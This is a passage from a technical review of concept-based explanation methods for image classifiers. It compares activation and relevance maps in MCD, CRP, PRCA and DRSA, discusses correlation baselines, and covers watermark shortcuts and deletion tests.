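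Hesse and colleagues also tested whether ignoring the absence of a feature can leave a bias in place. They trained a network on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion, and no malignant one, had a coloured patch beside it. The usual correction, which penalises the map for "benign" wherever it falls on the patch, raised accuracy on photographs without patches from 51 to 77 per cent. But when they put patches beside the malignant lesions, the corrected network recognised only 17 per cent of them, compared with 88 per cent without patches. It had apparently learned that a lesion with no patch is malignant.

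They then added a penalty on the map for "malignant" on benign photographs, where the patch had a negative value. Accuracy on photographs without patches rose to 81 per cent, the same as for a network trained on unbiased data. Recognition of malignant lesions with patches rose to 43 per cent, still less than half the rate without them, so the second penalty reduced the bias but did not remove it.

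## How closely do the two maps agree, and what makes them part?

Vielhaben and colleagues measured how well MCD's two maps agree on the test images of ten ImageNet classes, using the concepts they found in ResNet50v2. They set the negative values of each concept relevance map to zero and compared the rest with the concept's activation map. The mean Pearson correlation was 0.45. The correlation is 1 for a perfect increasing linear relationship, 0 for no linear relationship, and −1 for a perfect decreasing one. It does not depend on scale, so it doesn't matter that MCD normalises activations but not relevances.

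Vielhaben and colleagues call this result a sanity check confirming that relevance is high where a concept is strongly active. The check would probably have exposed a gross error, such as pairing the maps of different concepts. But the agreement is moderate. If a single pair of maps has a correlation of 0.45, a straight line fitted to the activations explains only 20 per cent of the variation in positive relevance.

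The figure also leaves out the negative values, which Vielhaben and colleagues describe as additional information. It has no chance baseline, so a reader can't tell how high the correlation would be for a class unrelated to the concept. At an average of 4.8 concepts per class, the figure would be a mean over about 48 concepts, and it could come from moderate correlations throughout or from a mixture of very high and very low ones.

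### Two correlations from CRP

Achtibat and colleagues report two much narrower measurements, both from an intermediate layer of a ResNet. They first averaged one channel's activation and relevance over images at each grid position. The correlation between the two sets of averages was 0.111, so the positions where the channel was most active on average were mostly not the ones where it was most relevant. They also compared the activation and relevance of a single strongly active neuron (one channel at one position) from image to image, and found a correlation of 0.547.

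It would be a mistake to rank these three numbers. MCD's figure is about positions within an image, for multi-dimensional concepts in the last convolutional layer, without negative relevances. CRP's figures are for one channel and one neuron in an earlier layer, where relevance also depends on the propagation rule. Even for the same data, the three calculations can give opposite answers. Suppose a channel has these values at two grid positions in two images:

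| | Activation, position 1 | Activation, position 2 | Relevance, position 1 | Relevance, position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 8 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Image 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Mean | 4.5 | 3 | 0.9 | 2.1 |

Within each image, relevance is proportional to activation, so their correlation is 1. The correlation between the averages is −1, and across the images it is −1 at position 1 and 1 at position 2. These correlations differ only because the channel gets 0.1 units of relevance per unit of activation in the first image and 1 in the second. Such a difference in ratio is expected when the images belong to different classes.

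For each channel in the convolutional layers of a VGG-16, Achtibat and colleagues also compared the images with the highest total activation to those with the highest total relevance. On average, the two sets shared less than 30 per cent of their images. In early layers, this low overlap is weak evidence of disagreement, because a pattern such as red stripes occurs in so many images that both sets could show it without sharing a single image.

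### Why some agreement is guaranteed

At the last convolutional layer, part of the agreement follows from the formulas. The relevance of concept l at a position is φ^l_xy · w. Since the component φ^l_xy lies inside the concept's subspace, only the part of w inside that subspace affects the product. Let p^l be this part, the perpendicular projection of w onto the subspace. (It equals w^l, the part used for global relevance, if the concepts are at right angles, but generally not otherwise.) Then

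r^l_xy = φ^l_xy · p^l = |φ^l_xy| · |p^l| · cos θ_xy,

where θ_xy is the angle between the component and p^l. A cosine is never above 1 or below −1, so

|r^l_xy| ≤ |φ^l_xy| · |p^l|.

The relevance map is therefore the activation map multiplied by a constant, |p^l|, and by a cosine that can change from place to place. Where the activation is zero, so is the relevance, and where the activation is weak, the relevance can't be large. A strong activation doesn't guarantee a large relevance, which can fall anywhere between the two limits.

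For concept 1 in the four-position example, p^l is (2, −1), which has a length of 2.24. Positions A and B both have an activation of 3, so their relevances can range from −6.71 to 6.71. The angle is 27 degrees at A, which gives a relevance of 6, and 117 degrees at B, which gives a relevance of −3. At C, the relevance can range from −5 to 5, but it is zero because the angle is 90 degrees.

If a concept has only one dimension, its component is a_xy c, where c is a direction of length 1 and a_xy is the amount of the concept at that position. The activation is |a_xy| and the relevance is a_xy (c · w), so

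|r^l_xy| = |c · w| · |φ^l_xy|.

Because the factor |c · w| is the same at every position, the two maps have exactly the same pattern apart from sign. If the amounts can't be negative, as with NMF or a single channel after a ReLU, the relevance also has the same sign at every position, and the correlation between the activation map and the signed relevance map is 1 or −1. The correlation is undefined if the concept has no weight for the class or the activation map is constant.

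With PCA, the amounts can be positive or negative, and cutting off negative relevances can make the two maps differ even when their absolute values match. Suppose the amounts at four positions are 2, −2, 1 and 0, and c · w is 1. The relevances are then also 2, −2, 1 and 0, and the activations are their absolute values, 2, 2, 1 and 0. Cutting off the negative relevance leaves 2, 0, 1 and 0, which has a correlation of 0.45 with the activations, coincidentally the same as MCD's figure.

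Any other difference in pattern at the last layer therefore requires a concept with more than one dimension. MCD's concepts have 44.2 dimensions on average, so the angle can vary a lot. In earlier layers, a single channel is enough to produce such a difference, because later layers can process the same activation differently at different positions.

The choice of propagation rule can also weaken the guarantee that relevance appears only where there is activation. Under the basic, z+ and αβ rules, an inactive neuron contributes nothing to the next layer and so receives no relevance. The flat rule gives every input an equal share of relevance, including inactive ones.

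Some methods make the two maps agree more than the mathematics requires. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) first makes a concept map, without reference to any class, by weighting the channels with a concept activation vector averaged over positions. To measure the concept's contribution to a class, it applies integrated gradients, an attribution method, to the layer's activations and keeps only the positive results. It then weights these by channel, multiplies them by the concept map and sums them. The multiplication removes any contribution where the concept map is zero, so a correlation between the concept map and the masked contributions would partly measure the effect of the masking.

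### What makes the maps differ

One reason the maps differ is that the concept matters little for the class. In the formula, |p^l| is then small, and relevance is low everywhere, however strong the activation. For example, the button filter was active on both a remote control and a laptop but mattered little for either class. Achtibat and colleagues give a second example from the second-to-last convolutional layer of a VGG-16, where one channel responded to both cars and coarse patterns. The image with the highest total activation showed an ambulance, yet the channel ranked only 27th in relevance for that image, with 0.8 per cent of the layer's total absolute relevance. For a photograph of an alligator, it ranked second, with 5.1 per cent.

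De Santis and colleagues point out that two concepts the network recognises in the same part of an image can have similar activation maps but contribute very differently to a class. The correlation between a concept's activation map and its relevance map does not reveal this difference, because correlation ignores scale. If a class gives a one-dimensional concept a tiny positive weight, the correlation is still 1, even though the concept has almost no effect on the logit.

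The maps can also differ because the concept appears in a form unusual for the class. |p^l| may then be large, but the component points in a different direction from p^l, as at position B in the four-position example. Vielhaben and colleagues describe relevance as roughly a measure of typicality, and that description fits this cause best. A "wheel" concept might be equally active on a van's wheel and a bicycle's, but only the van's wheel would raise the logit for "police van".

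Achtibat and colleagues found a similar effect for colour in the first layer of their bird classifier. Channels 38 and 55 both activated most strongly on green. In a photograph with green and yellow parts, both activation maps highlighted the green. Channel 38's relevance also peaked on a green patch, but channel 55's peaked on a yellow one.

The filters' weights help explain this. Both filters respond positively to the pixels' green values, but red lowers channel 38's response and blue lowers channel 55's. Yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green, so it suppresses channel 38 but activates channel 55 almost as much as pure green does. A later filter that subtracted channel 38 from channel 55 would respond to yellow and hardly at all to green. The network may not do exactly this, but some similar step must follow, because a single channel followed only by linear steps would have the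 same pattern in both maps.

A later layer can also block a concept's path to the class score, as in the earlier example of ReLU(x1 − x2), where two strongly active channels received no relevance. A blocked channel may still be relevant through other neurons, and the path may be open at another position in the same image. Such blocking cannot happen at the last convolutional layer of a ResNet, because no ReLU follows it.

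The orthogonal complement in the police van photograph is a fourth case. It was slightly active, but its relevance was negative. The class score depends on the complement, because a large part of the class weight vector lies inside it. The complement's components must therefore have pointed, on average, away from that part. There is the least reason to expect activation and relevance to match in the complement, because it has so many dimensions and no common pattern.

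### How much agreement would chance produce?

Because of the guaranteed agreement, zero is the wrong baseline for MCD's 0.45. Consider a class whose weights are random numbers with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of σ. The relevance of a concept at any position is then random too, with a mean of 0 and a root-mean-square size of

σ · |φ^l_xy|.

This is the activation map multiplied by σ, so the activation map shows where relevance would typically be large for a class with random weights.

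A closely related problem arises in a common test of explanation methods, in which researchers replace the weights of a network's upper layers with random ones and see whether the maps change. Researchers have rejected some methods because their maps changed too little. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue that the maps should be expected to keep some of their structure, since strongly active features tend to contribute strongly even when the weights above them are random.

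The proof covers a single neuron, such as a class logit with random weights, that has one group of strongly active inputs and one group of weakly active inputs. If the groups are the same size and every strong input is at least five times as large as every weak one, the weak group's total contribution is unlikely to match the strong group's. When the strong group's total is positive, the probability that the weak group's total equals or exceeds it is at most about 6 per cent.

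Binder and colleagues also randomised the upper layers of a VGG-16 and computed LRP maps for the correct class. The outline of a fish, a golf ball and the hole on the green still stood out, while a lake's surface and the grass remained irrelevant. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease detection, compared Grad-CAM maps from before and after randomisation on 40 images. The mean rank correlation was 0.39 when only the final classifier's weights were randomised and 0.18 when the whole network was. These figures compare relevance maps with one another, so they are not a baseline for MCD, but they show that maps can agree noticeably without sharing the trained class weights.

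For MCD, a rough calculation gives an idea of the baseline. Suppose that each component points in an independent random direction within a concept of many dimensions. Its relevance is then the activation multiplied by a random number that is equally likely to be positive or negative. After the negative values are set to zero, the expected correlation with the activation map is approximately

0.40 v / √(0.50 v² + 0.34),

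where v is the standard deviation of the activation map divided by its mean. For v = 0.5, 1 and 2, this gives 0.29, 0.44 and 0.52. MCD's figure of 0.45 is well within this range.

Real components do not point in independent random directions. Components at neighbouring positions are probably similar, which could raise the baseline, because the correlation is 1 if all the components share one direction and the class supports that direction. The calculation therefore does not prove that 0.45 is a chance result, but it does mean that 0.45 alone is not evidence that ResNet50v2 relies on a concept where the concept is most active.

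Keeping the negative values largely solves the problem. Changing the sign of the class weight vector changes the sign of every relevance value, and therefore of the correlation. If the random weights are as likely to be w as −w, the mean correlation between the activation map and the signed relevance map is zero. Binder and colleagues note that randomisation tests are especially misleading when they use absolute scores instead of signed ones.

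### What a fuller comparison would report

Concept 1 in the four-position example shows how much such choices matter. Its activations are 3, 3, 2.24 and 0. The table compares them with its relevances for three sets of class weights. The third set is the first plus (0, 3, 0, 0).

| Class weights | Relevance at A, B, C and D | Correlation with positive part | Correlation with signed map |
|---|---|---|---|
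| Class 1: (2, −1, 1, −0.5) | 6, −3, 0, 0 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Class 2: (−1, 2, 1, 0.5) | −3, 6, 3, 0 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Class 1, shifted: (2, 2, 1, −0.5) | 6, 6, 6, 0 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

For class 1, the correlation of 0.44 with the positive part is the lowest that any class weights could produce for this concept and image, so it should not be read as moderate agreement. If the direction of p^l is random, a quarter of cases have no positive relevance, and the correlation averages about 0.57 in the rest. The agreement for class 1 is thus worse than chance by this measure. The signed correlation of 0.18 is slightly above its baseline of zero, but with only four positions this difference means little.

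Applying this shift to every class in a softmax network changes no prediction but raises the correlation from 0.44 to 0.97 (last row). A comparison should therefore first centre the class weights or use the difference between two classes. The problem matters less for ResNet50v2 because of its multilabel loss.

A fuller version of MCD's measurement would use the same images and concepts and compute the correlations on the 7 by 7 grid, since enlarging the maps adds no evidence. It would report both signed and positive-part correlations for each concept, alongside the concept's number of dimensions, and keep the orthogonal complement separate. It would also report how many relevance maps had no positive values. The positive part of such a map is zero everywhere, so its correlation is undefined, and the mean depends on whether researchers drop these maps or count their correlations as zero.

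Each correlation needs baselines. Random class weights would show how much agreement comes from the activations alone. The weights of the network's other classes would be a stricter test, because they have the structure that training produces. If the activation map of a police van's "livery" concept agreed no better with the concept's relevance map for "police van" than with its relevance map for "golden retriever", the agreement would not be specific to police vans. A third baseline would compare a concept's relevance map with the activation map of a different concept in the same photograph, because all of an object's concepts tend to be active on or near the object, and that alone could produce a correlation.

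Even with good baselines, a correlation would not show why two maps differ. The relevance formula suggests also reporting |p^l| and a map of cos θ_xy. A small |p^l| means that the class depends little on the concept. A large |p^l| with a cosine near or below zero means that the concept is present in a form that does not support the class. For concept 1 and class 1, the cosines at A, B and C are 0.89, −0.45 and 0, and the cosine at D is undefined because the concept is absent. In practice, positions with very weak activation would have to be masked, since the direction of a tiny component is mostly noise.

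### Testing units by activation and by relevance

Correlations between maps show whether activation and relevance have similar patterns. The October 2026 genomics study *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* instead compares the conclusions a researcher would draw from activation and from relevance. Its method, CUTTIE, tests whether a group of units carries information about a measured outcome that the rest of the layer does not. It starts with the whole layer and tests smaller groups, down to single units, only where it has found such information. The procedure limits the probability of any false finding, usually to 5 per cent.

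The researchers ran it on simulated DNA for which they knew the right answer. They inserted 32 short motifs at random into sequences of 512 letters and built a network with one unit to detect each motif. Half of the motifs affected the outcome. The network used half of the units, but these were only partly the right ones:

| Units | Motif affects the outcome | Network uses the unit | Found by activation | Found by relevance |
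|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 9–16 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 17–24 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 25–32 | No | No | No | No |

With about 2,000 sequences or more, the tests found nearly all the units they should have. Activation identified the informative units whether or not the network used them, while CRP relevance identified only those that were both informative and used. Neither identified units 17 to 24, shortcuts that the network relied on even though their motifs had no effect on the outcome.

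A simple ranking by relevance did worse. The eight units with the highest mean absolute relevance included at least one wrong unit in almost every run. In the run the researchers show in detail, five of the eight were shortcuts. High relevance means that the network uses a unit, but the unit may not be informative about the real outcome.

In another version of the simulation, the motifs of shortcuts 21 to 24 tended to occur together with those of units 9 to 12, which were informative but not used by the network. Activation tests still treated the shortcuts as uninformative, because units 9 to 12 already supplied the same information. But units without relevance, such as units 9 to 12, drop out of the relevance tests, which left the shortcuts with information that no remaining unit had. With enough data, the relevance tests therefore selected the shortcuts, so a unit can pass a relevance test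 because its motif tends to occur with that of an informative unit the network does not use.

This simulation isolates only one of the causes of disagreement. Its network has a single convolutional layer and a linear output, so a unit's relevance for a class is either practically the same as its activation or zero. The simulation has no multi-dimensional concepts or blocked paths. A mean correlation over only the units with nonzero relevance would be about 1 and would hide that the network does not use half of the layer.

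The researchers also applied CUTTIE to a trained network that predicts how accessible DNA is in 12 cell types of zebrafish embryos. The tests selected 112 of its 352 convolutional units, and many of the patterns these units detected matched known motifs in the appropriate cell types. However, the researchers used only relevance for this network, so it is unknown how many other units activation would have found or how many of the 112 it would have missed.

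## Should a concept be identified with the prediction left out?

In the DNA simulation, activation and relevance picked out different units. Researchers face a similar choice in most studies of image classifiers when they decide what a concept stands for. They usually look at prototypes, the images in which the concept is strongest, and they can measure strength by either activation or relevance.

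Vielhaben and colleagues choose activation maps because these maps "do not entangle concept activation and model prediction", which makes a concept easier to identify. The maps also show structure in feature space that may not contribute to the class score. Their example is the police van photograph, where the orthogonal complement was slightly active but had no positive relevance.

Achtibat and colleagues argue for using relevance to identify a concept. A unit in a late layer may respond to green, yellow, red and halved apples, while the network's predictions rely on only a few of these forms. Adversarial images, which are altered to mislead a network, can also activate a unit strongly without being typical of what the unit does. Achtibat and colleagues therefore look for images in which the unit contributed to a prediction, a method they call Relevance Maximization, or RelMax.

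### Ranking images by activation or relevance

Both methods give every image in a collection a score and keep the images with the highest scores. For a channel with activation a_xy and relevance R_xy at each grid position, there are four possible scores:

- largest activation: max a_xy
- summed activation: Σ a_xy
- largest relevance: max R_xy
- summed relevance: Σ R_xy

MCD also uses the largest activation, but measures it by the length of the concept component instead of a_xy. Vielhaben and colleagues show the top three test images for each concept.

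Suppose a channel's activation is 9 at one position in the first image, 3 at four positions in the second, and 0 everywhere else. Ranking the images by their largest activation puts the first on top, while ranking them by the sum puts the second on top, by 12 to 9. The sum favours textures and repeated objects, while the maximum favours small, isolated objects.

Computing relevance also requires a class. Achtibat and colleagues use each image's labelled class by default, but a user can choose any class. At the last convolutional layer, a channel's relevance for a fixed class is its activation times a constant weight. Ranking images by relevance therefore gives the same order as ranking them by activation if the weight is positive, and the reverse order if it is negative. With labelled classes, the weight depends on each image's class, so an activation of 4 with a weight of 0.5 ranks above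 an activation of 10 with a weight of 0.1.

The choice between the sum and the maximum can change what a channel appears to represent. In a VGG-16, Achtibat and colleagues found a channel whose examples had a maritime theme under three of the four scores, but the fourth, maximum activation, mostly selected dogs' legs with long fur. The classes for which the channel was most relevant on average included "scuba diver", "sea snake" and "tiger shark". For another channel, three scores selected bow ties and neckties, while summed activation selected round shapes and orange objects.

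Across the network's convolutional layers, the two relevance scores shared more of their images than the two activation scores did. Achtibat and colleagues take this as evidence that relevance is more robust. The agreement does make the choice between the relevance scores less important, but some of it may come from the class labels. Both relevance scores favour images from classes that depend heavily on the channel, so they could agree even if they ranked the images within a class very differently.

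### The watermark on the safe

Achtibat and colleagues' main example used a VGG-16 with batch normalisation and a photograph of a safe. An ordinary LRP map highlighted a horizontal band across the middle of the photograph that contained a watermark. For each filter in a later convolutional layer, they added up the relevance within this band, then examined the filters with the highest totals, including filter 361.

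The images that most strongly activated these filters suggested the concept "white strokes". For filter 361, they included spider webs and whiskers. The images with the highest relevance mostly showed written characters, which suggested that the network was using the filters to detect the watermark as evidence of a safe.

To test how much the prediction depended on this shortcut, the researchers set the 20 filters with the most relevance in the watermark region to zero, one after another, and recorded the network's confidence in its four most likely classes. The filters had helped the prediction of "safe" but were not decisive, so the network must also have used other features of the photograph. It could depend more on the watermark in other photographs.

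A similar test had a different result on an image of a man standing in water, which the network had classified as "swimming trunks". Switching off filters that responded to bare skin quickly reduced the network's confidence. In both cases a suspicious feature had high relevance, but only switching off filters showed how much the classification depended on it.

Achtibat and colleagues then searched for other classes in which filter 361 was highly relevant. They found similar watermarks in photographs of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers. Many were so faint that they were easy to miss, but CRP maps for the filter confirmed that its relevance came from the lettering. The filter was also relevant for pumas, where it responded to the whiskers, and for spider webs, where it responded to the web.

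The case is good evidence for looking at relevance, because the examples chosen by activation showed no sign of a watermark. But those examples did accurately show some of the filter's legitimate uses, including whiskers and webs. Someone who had seen only the lettering might have mistaken the filter for a watermark detector and deleted it. Achtibat and colleagues warn that deleting it could harm the classes that use it properly, and suggest separately correcting the classes affected by the watermark.

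### When the description depends on the class

One concept can get several descriptions when it is identified by relevance. In a VGG-16, filter 457 was most relevant on average for "strawberry", "ambulance" and "hen". The examples for these classes showed red berries, red stripes, and the red fleshy growths on a hen's head. Someone who saw only the "hen" examples might call the filter a detector for part of a bird.

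Achtibat and colleagues see the dependence on class as an advantage, because comparing the sets makes the common pattern easier to recognise. For another filter, the sets for "thimble", "limpkin" (a speckled wading bird) and "chain mail" all contained regular dots. This works well if a user compares several classes, but a description based on only one class can mix the concept with other things typical of that class.

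Using the prediction to identify a concept also risks circular reasoning. If a user picks the images in which a filter most raised the score for "safe", whatever those images show will appear to support "safe". Reporting that the filter supports "safe" then adds little, because the selection guaranteed it. Examples chosen by activation describe the filter without assuming what it supports, which is the strongest reason to leave the prediction out when identifying a concept.

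A user who looks only at the top of a relevance ranking also misses evidence against the class. The keyboard filter from the earlier button example had negative relevance for "remote control", so photographs in which it lowered the "remote control" score would not be among the top examples for that class. Those photographs would be the most useful for finding out what the network uses as evidence against a remote control.

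At the last layer of a softmax network, the predictions may not determine even the ranking for one class. Suppose the four positions in the earlier example are separate images, each with a single grid position. The table ranks the first three by the strength of concept 1, which is absent from the fourth.

| Score | Image A | Image B | Image C | Top example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 3 | 3 | 2.24 | A and B |
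| Relevance for class 1 | 6 | −3 | 0 | A |
| Relevance for class 2 | −3 | 6 | 3 | B |
| Relevance for class 1, shifted | 6 | 6 | 6 | A, B and C |

The shift changes no prediction, but it makes B and C as good as A unless the user centres the class weights first. In earlier layers, the ranking can also change with the propagation rule.

### When the strongest examples are not the useful ones

Activation has the opposite weakness, since a strongly active form of a concept may have little to do with the network's decisions. For example, the VGG-16 channel for cars and coarse patterns was active but hardly relevant in a photograph of an ambulance. Eight of the ten classes that activated it most on average were vehicles, and the other two were "banana" and "artichoke". The top classes by relevance were "alligator", "limousine" and "crocodile". The activation examples were brightly coloured, while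 the relevance examples were mostly grey, so a user who relied on activation would probably have overestimated the importance of colour.

MCD's concepts can have this problem even at the last layer. In the table, A and B are equally good prototypes by activation, although B opposes class 1. If a concept's top three images all resembled B, they would give a poor idea of what supports class 1. Checking the sign of each prototype's relevance would reveal this without changing how the prototypes were chosen.

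However, a pattern with low relevance for the labelled class can still affect the network's output. In the photographs of dogs' legs, the channel with the maritime theme may have changed the scores of other classes. Showing that it had no effect there would require switching it off and checking the scores of all classes.

Activation shows what makes a unit respond, while relevance shows where that response contributes most to a given class. Achtibat and colleagues recommend looking at both sets of examples, but advise some caution about extreme cases among the activation examples. For filter 361, the combined description would be "thin white lines, which the network often uses to detect lettering".

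Neither ranking can separate patterns that always occur together, so a more varied set of images will sometimes help more than a different score. In Achtibat and colleagues' bird classifier, the examples for a channel often showed whole birds of one species with many features in common. Adding ImageNet photographs to the collection made it easier to see that one channel responded to red spots and another to small dots.

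### Searching for concepts with relevance as a guide

The same choice arises earlier, when a method is still looking for concepts. MCD and ICE search for patterns in the activations alone. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) instead searches for the parts of feature space that contribute most to a prediction.

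They describe each feature vector a together with a context vector c, which gives the relevance per unit of activation in each channel:

c_j = R_j / a_j.

If two channels have activations a = (3, 1) and relevances (3, −1), the context vector c is (1, −1). The relevance of a subspace is the dot product of c with the orthogonal projection of a onto that subspace. For orthogonal concepts, this is MCD's relevance formula with c in place of the class weights.

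Principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) finds the subspace with the highest average relevance. It is a variant of PCA, and replacing the context vector c with the activation vector a turns it into PCA without the usual subtraction of the mean. PRCA can therefore ignore a direction in which activations are large but do not affect the class score.

Maximising relevance can produce a direction with negative relevance even when no channel lowers the class score. Suppose the feature vector is (4, 1) and the context vector is (0, 1), so the first channel contributes nothing and the second contributes the total relevance of 1. PRCA gives the direction (0.62, 0.79), which has a relevance of 2.56. The perpendicular direction therefore has a relevance of −1.56.

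At the last convolutional layer, the context vector is the same constant multiple of the class weight vector at every position and in every image. PRCA's formula then yields only one direction with positive average relevance, halfway between the average feature vector and the class weight vector, so PRCA cannot separate a van's wheels from its blue lights. In earlier layers the context vector varies, and PRCA can find more than one such direction.

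The second method, disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), is designed to separate concepts by dividing feature space into several subspaces at right angles to one another. It adjusts the subspaces so that each has very high positive relevance in some images, while favouring a balance of relevance between them so that no single subspace takes it all. For "basketball", four subspaces in a VGG16 corresponded roughly to the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball.

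Vielhaben and colleagues object that this approach depends on an external attribution method and requires concepts to be at right angles to each other. The first objection applies mainly to earlier layers, where the choice of attribution method affects the context vector. Their experiments give some support to the second, since perpendicular concepts failed to separate a dog's head from its fur. But a search based on activations can have the same restriction, so the second objection is not an argument against using relevance.

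### How much relevance improves the search

Chormai and colleagues tested the effect of relevance by replacing the context vector in PRCA and DRSA with the activations and leaving the rest of each method unchanged. This turns PRCA into PCA and DRSA into a method they call DSA. They used 50 ImageNet classes, with 10,000 feature vectors per class, and seven classes of scene photographs for ResNet18.

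The subspaces were evaluated by computing a pixel map for each and removing image patches from most to least relevant. With four subspaces, the top patches from all four maps were removed at the same time. The table summarises how high the class score stayed during the removal, so lower values are better. The two VGG16 networks have different trained weights.

| Network and attribution method | One direction: PCA | One direction: PRCA | Four subspaces: random | Four subspaces: DSA | Four subspaces: DRSA |
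|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First VGG16, LRP | 7.92 | 5.36 | 4.07 | 3.20 | 2.81 |
| Second VGG16, LRP | 6.45 | 4.91 | 3.47 | 2.80 | 2.53 |
| NFNet-F0, LRP | 6.64 | 3.84 | 3.39 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| First VGG16, Shapley values | 6.07 | 5.75 | 2.96 | 2.76 | 2.52 |
| Second VGG16, Shapley values | 5.85 | 5.56 | 2.78 | 2.64 | 2.45 |
| ResNet18, LRP | 3.89 | 3.80 | 3.23 | 2.40 | 2.16 |

With LRP, relevance made a large difference for a single direction on three of the four networks. The exception was ResNet18, where the researchers used the last convolutional layer and the gain was well within the margin of error. This is consistent with there being little for PRCA to use at that layer. On NFNet-F0, a newer convolutional network, PCA did worse than a random direction, which scored 5.46.

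With four subspaces, relevance mattered less. With LRP, activations alone accounted for more than two thirds of the improvement over random subspaces, and for all of it on NFNet-F0. With Shapley values, the share was a little under half. A search in activations can therefore find much of what the network uses without being guided by the prediction.

The test also favours the relevance-guided methods, because it measures how well concepts locate the evidence behind a class score, which is close to what these methods optimise. It does not measure whether people can recognise the concepts or whether the concepts cover structure that does not affect the class score. Neither group compared MCD with DRSA, so these results do not show which would work better on the same network.

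DRSA's clearest practical benefit was in another watermark problem. A VGG16 had learned to associate a watermark of Chinese characters with cartons, and one of the four "carton" subspaces captured it. That subspace's relevance distinguished images whose classification relied on the watermark from those whose classification did not, with an AUROC of 0.909, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SpRAy, a method that groups whole LRP maps, reached 0.842. This comparison does not show whether DSA would also have found the watermark.

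Chormai and colleagues then added such watermarks to a quarter of the photographs of crates, envelopes, packets and safes. Accuracy on these classes and "carton" fell from about 82 to 76 per cent. They subtracted the watermark subspace's relevance from the "carton" logit only when that relevance exceeded its average, which raised accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. Retraining the last layer on watermarked images raised accuracy by 4.8 points but required making such images first. The subtraction changes only the "carton" score, so it is the kind of class-specific correction that Achtibat and colleagues recommended for filter 361.

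### Using both criteria

*VITAL* (2025) generates artificial images to illustrate what a neuron responds to, rather than ranking photographs. It adjusts each image until the distribution of its features matches that of real reference images. It can also weight each feature by activation times relevance, to keep out background features that are active but unrelated to the neuron.

For a hidden neuron, this relevance measures how much earlier features contribute to the neuron, not how much the neuron contributes to a class. The resulting image can therefore leave out features irrelevant to the neuron without depending on the prediction. This image is closer to a CRP map that starts from a concept than to an example chosen by RelMax.

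*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) gives each concept two directions. The decoding direction measures how much of the concept is present, and the encoding direction describes how the feature vector changes when that amount changes. The two differ when other content overlaps with the concept. Suppose the concept adds multiples of (1, 0) to the feature vector and unrelated content adds multiples of (1, 1). Two units of the concept and three of the other content give (5, 3). Taking the dot product with the decoding direction (1, −1) cancels the unrelated content and gives the correct amount, 5 − 3 = 2, whereas using the encoding direction (1, 0) would give 5.

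The decoding direction is then enough to locate a concept, without reference to a class. To map the concept's contribution to a class, Doumanoglou and colleagues multiply the amount of the concept at each position by a coefficient that relates the encoding direction to the class. If this coefficient is the dot product of the encoding direction and the class weights, the result at the last layer equals MCD's relevance for a one-dimensional concept. With class weights of (2, −1), the coefficient in the example is 2 and the contribution is 4.

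The search for these directions uses the prediction as well as grouping feature vectors by direction. It favours concepts for which an ambiguous reading goes together with an uncertain prediction. On synthetic data, the method recovered the true pairs of directions, and on real networks its concepts often scored substantially better on interpretability measures than those from PCA or NMF. The researchers then name each concept by comparing where its detector responds with human labels, as in *Network Dissection*, so the name depends only on the concept's presence. The prediction still affects which concepts are found, and the method may overlook patterns that the network represents but hardly uses.

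## How well do the maps hold up in tests?

Researchers have tested concept maps by deleting parts of photographs, by comparing the maps with labelled regions, and by asking people to use them. Some tests examine only one of the two maps and others both together, so it isn't always clear which map is responsible for a good result.

### Deleting concepts from a photograph

If a network relies on a concept, removing that concept from photographs should lower its accuracy. Vielhaben and colleagues tested MCD this way, using a procedure from earlier work on ACE. They removed concepts one at a time, from the most relevant to the least, and recorded how quickly the network's accuracy fell.

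The test uses the activation maps to assign each pixel to the concept with the highest activation there, so the concepts' regions do not overlap. Vielhaben and colleagues then pool each concept's relevance map over its own region and remove the regions in order, starting with the highest value. The orthogonal complement is assigned pixels in the same way, but its region is never removed.

They filled each hole with an inpainting algorithm, which generates plausible content from the surrounding pixels. A plain grey patch would look unlike anything in the training photographs, and the network might fail for that reason alone. They also plotted accuracy against the share of pixels removed instead of the number of concepts. Otherwise, a method with large regions would look better just because it deleted more of the picture.

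The test used ResNet50v2, the ten ImageNet classes from the other MCD experiments, and enough concepts to reach a completeness score of 0.5. Among the methods that found more than one useful concept, standard MCD had the steepest fall in accuracy, ahead of MCD with k-means and ACE. The comparison with ACE is not quite even, because ACE has no relevance score for a single image. Vielhaben and colleagues ordered its concepts by their TCAV scores, which are the same for every image of a class, so some of ACE's deficit may come from the order of removal rather than from its concepts.

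For the two methods with perpendicular concepts, PCA and the rotated version of MCD, accuracy instead fell after the first removal and then levelled off. The first concept covered nearly the whole object, so later removals deleted little that affected the network's classification.

A single concept that covers the entire object would make the curve fall as steeply as possible, but a user would learn no more from it than from an ordinary heatmap. Vielhaben and colleagues therefore count a steep fall as a success only if it continues beyond the first concept. This is sensible, but it leaves the test without a single score for ranking methods.

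### Deleting and inserting segments

Grobrügge and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 for HU-MCD, their segment-based version of MCD. They left out segments that belonged to the complement and ranked the concepts by the average relevance of their segments. They used 500 validation photographs, 50 from each of the same ten classes, and removed only concepts that appeared in at least three quarters of the images.

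They also ran the reverse test, concept insertion, which starts from a fully masked image and reveals the concepts one by one, again from the most relevant to the least. If the explanation is good, the network should return to the correct answer after only a small part of the image is revealed. Vielhaben and colleagues had avoided this test because an almost empty image is so far from a normal photograph that the network's response may mean little.

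HU-MCD did better than both MCD and ACE in the deletion test. In the insertion test, ACE was close to random, and HU-MCD was better than MCD at some points and about equal at others. The results appear as curves without a table of values, so the size of the advantage is hard to state.

HU-MCD's advantage doesn't show that its relevance values are more accurate. A segment follows the edge of a wheel closely, while an enlarged grid cell includes some of the road beside it. Deleting the segment therefore removes the wheel by deleting fewer pixels, which makes the curve steeper even if both methods rank the concepts identically.

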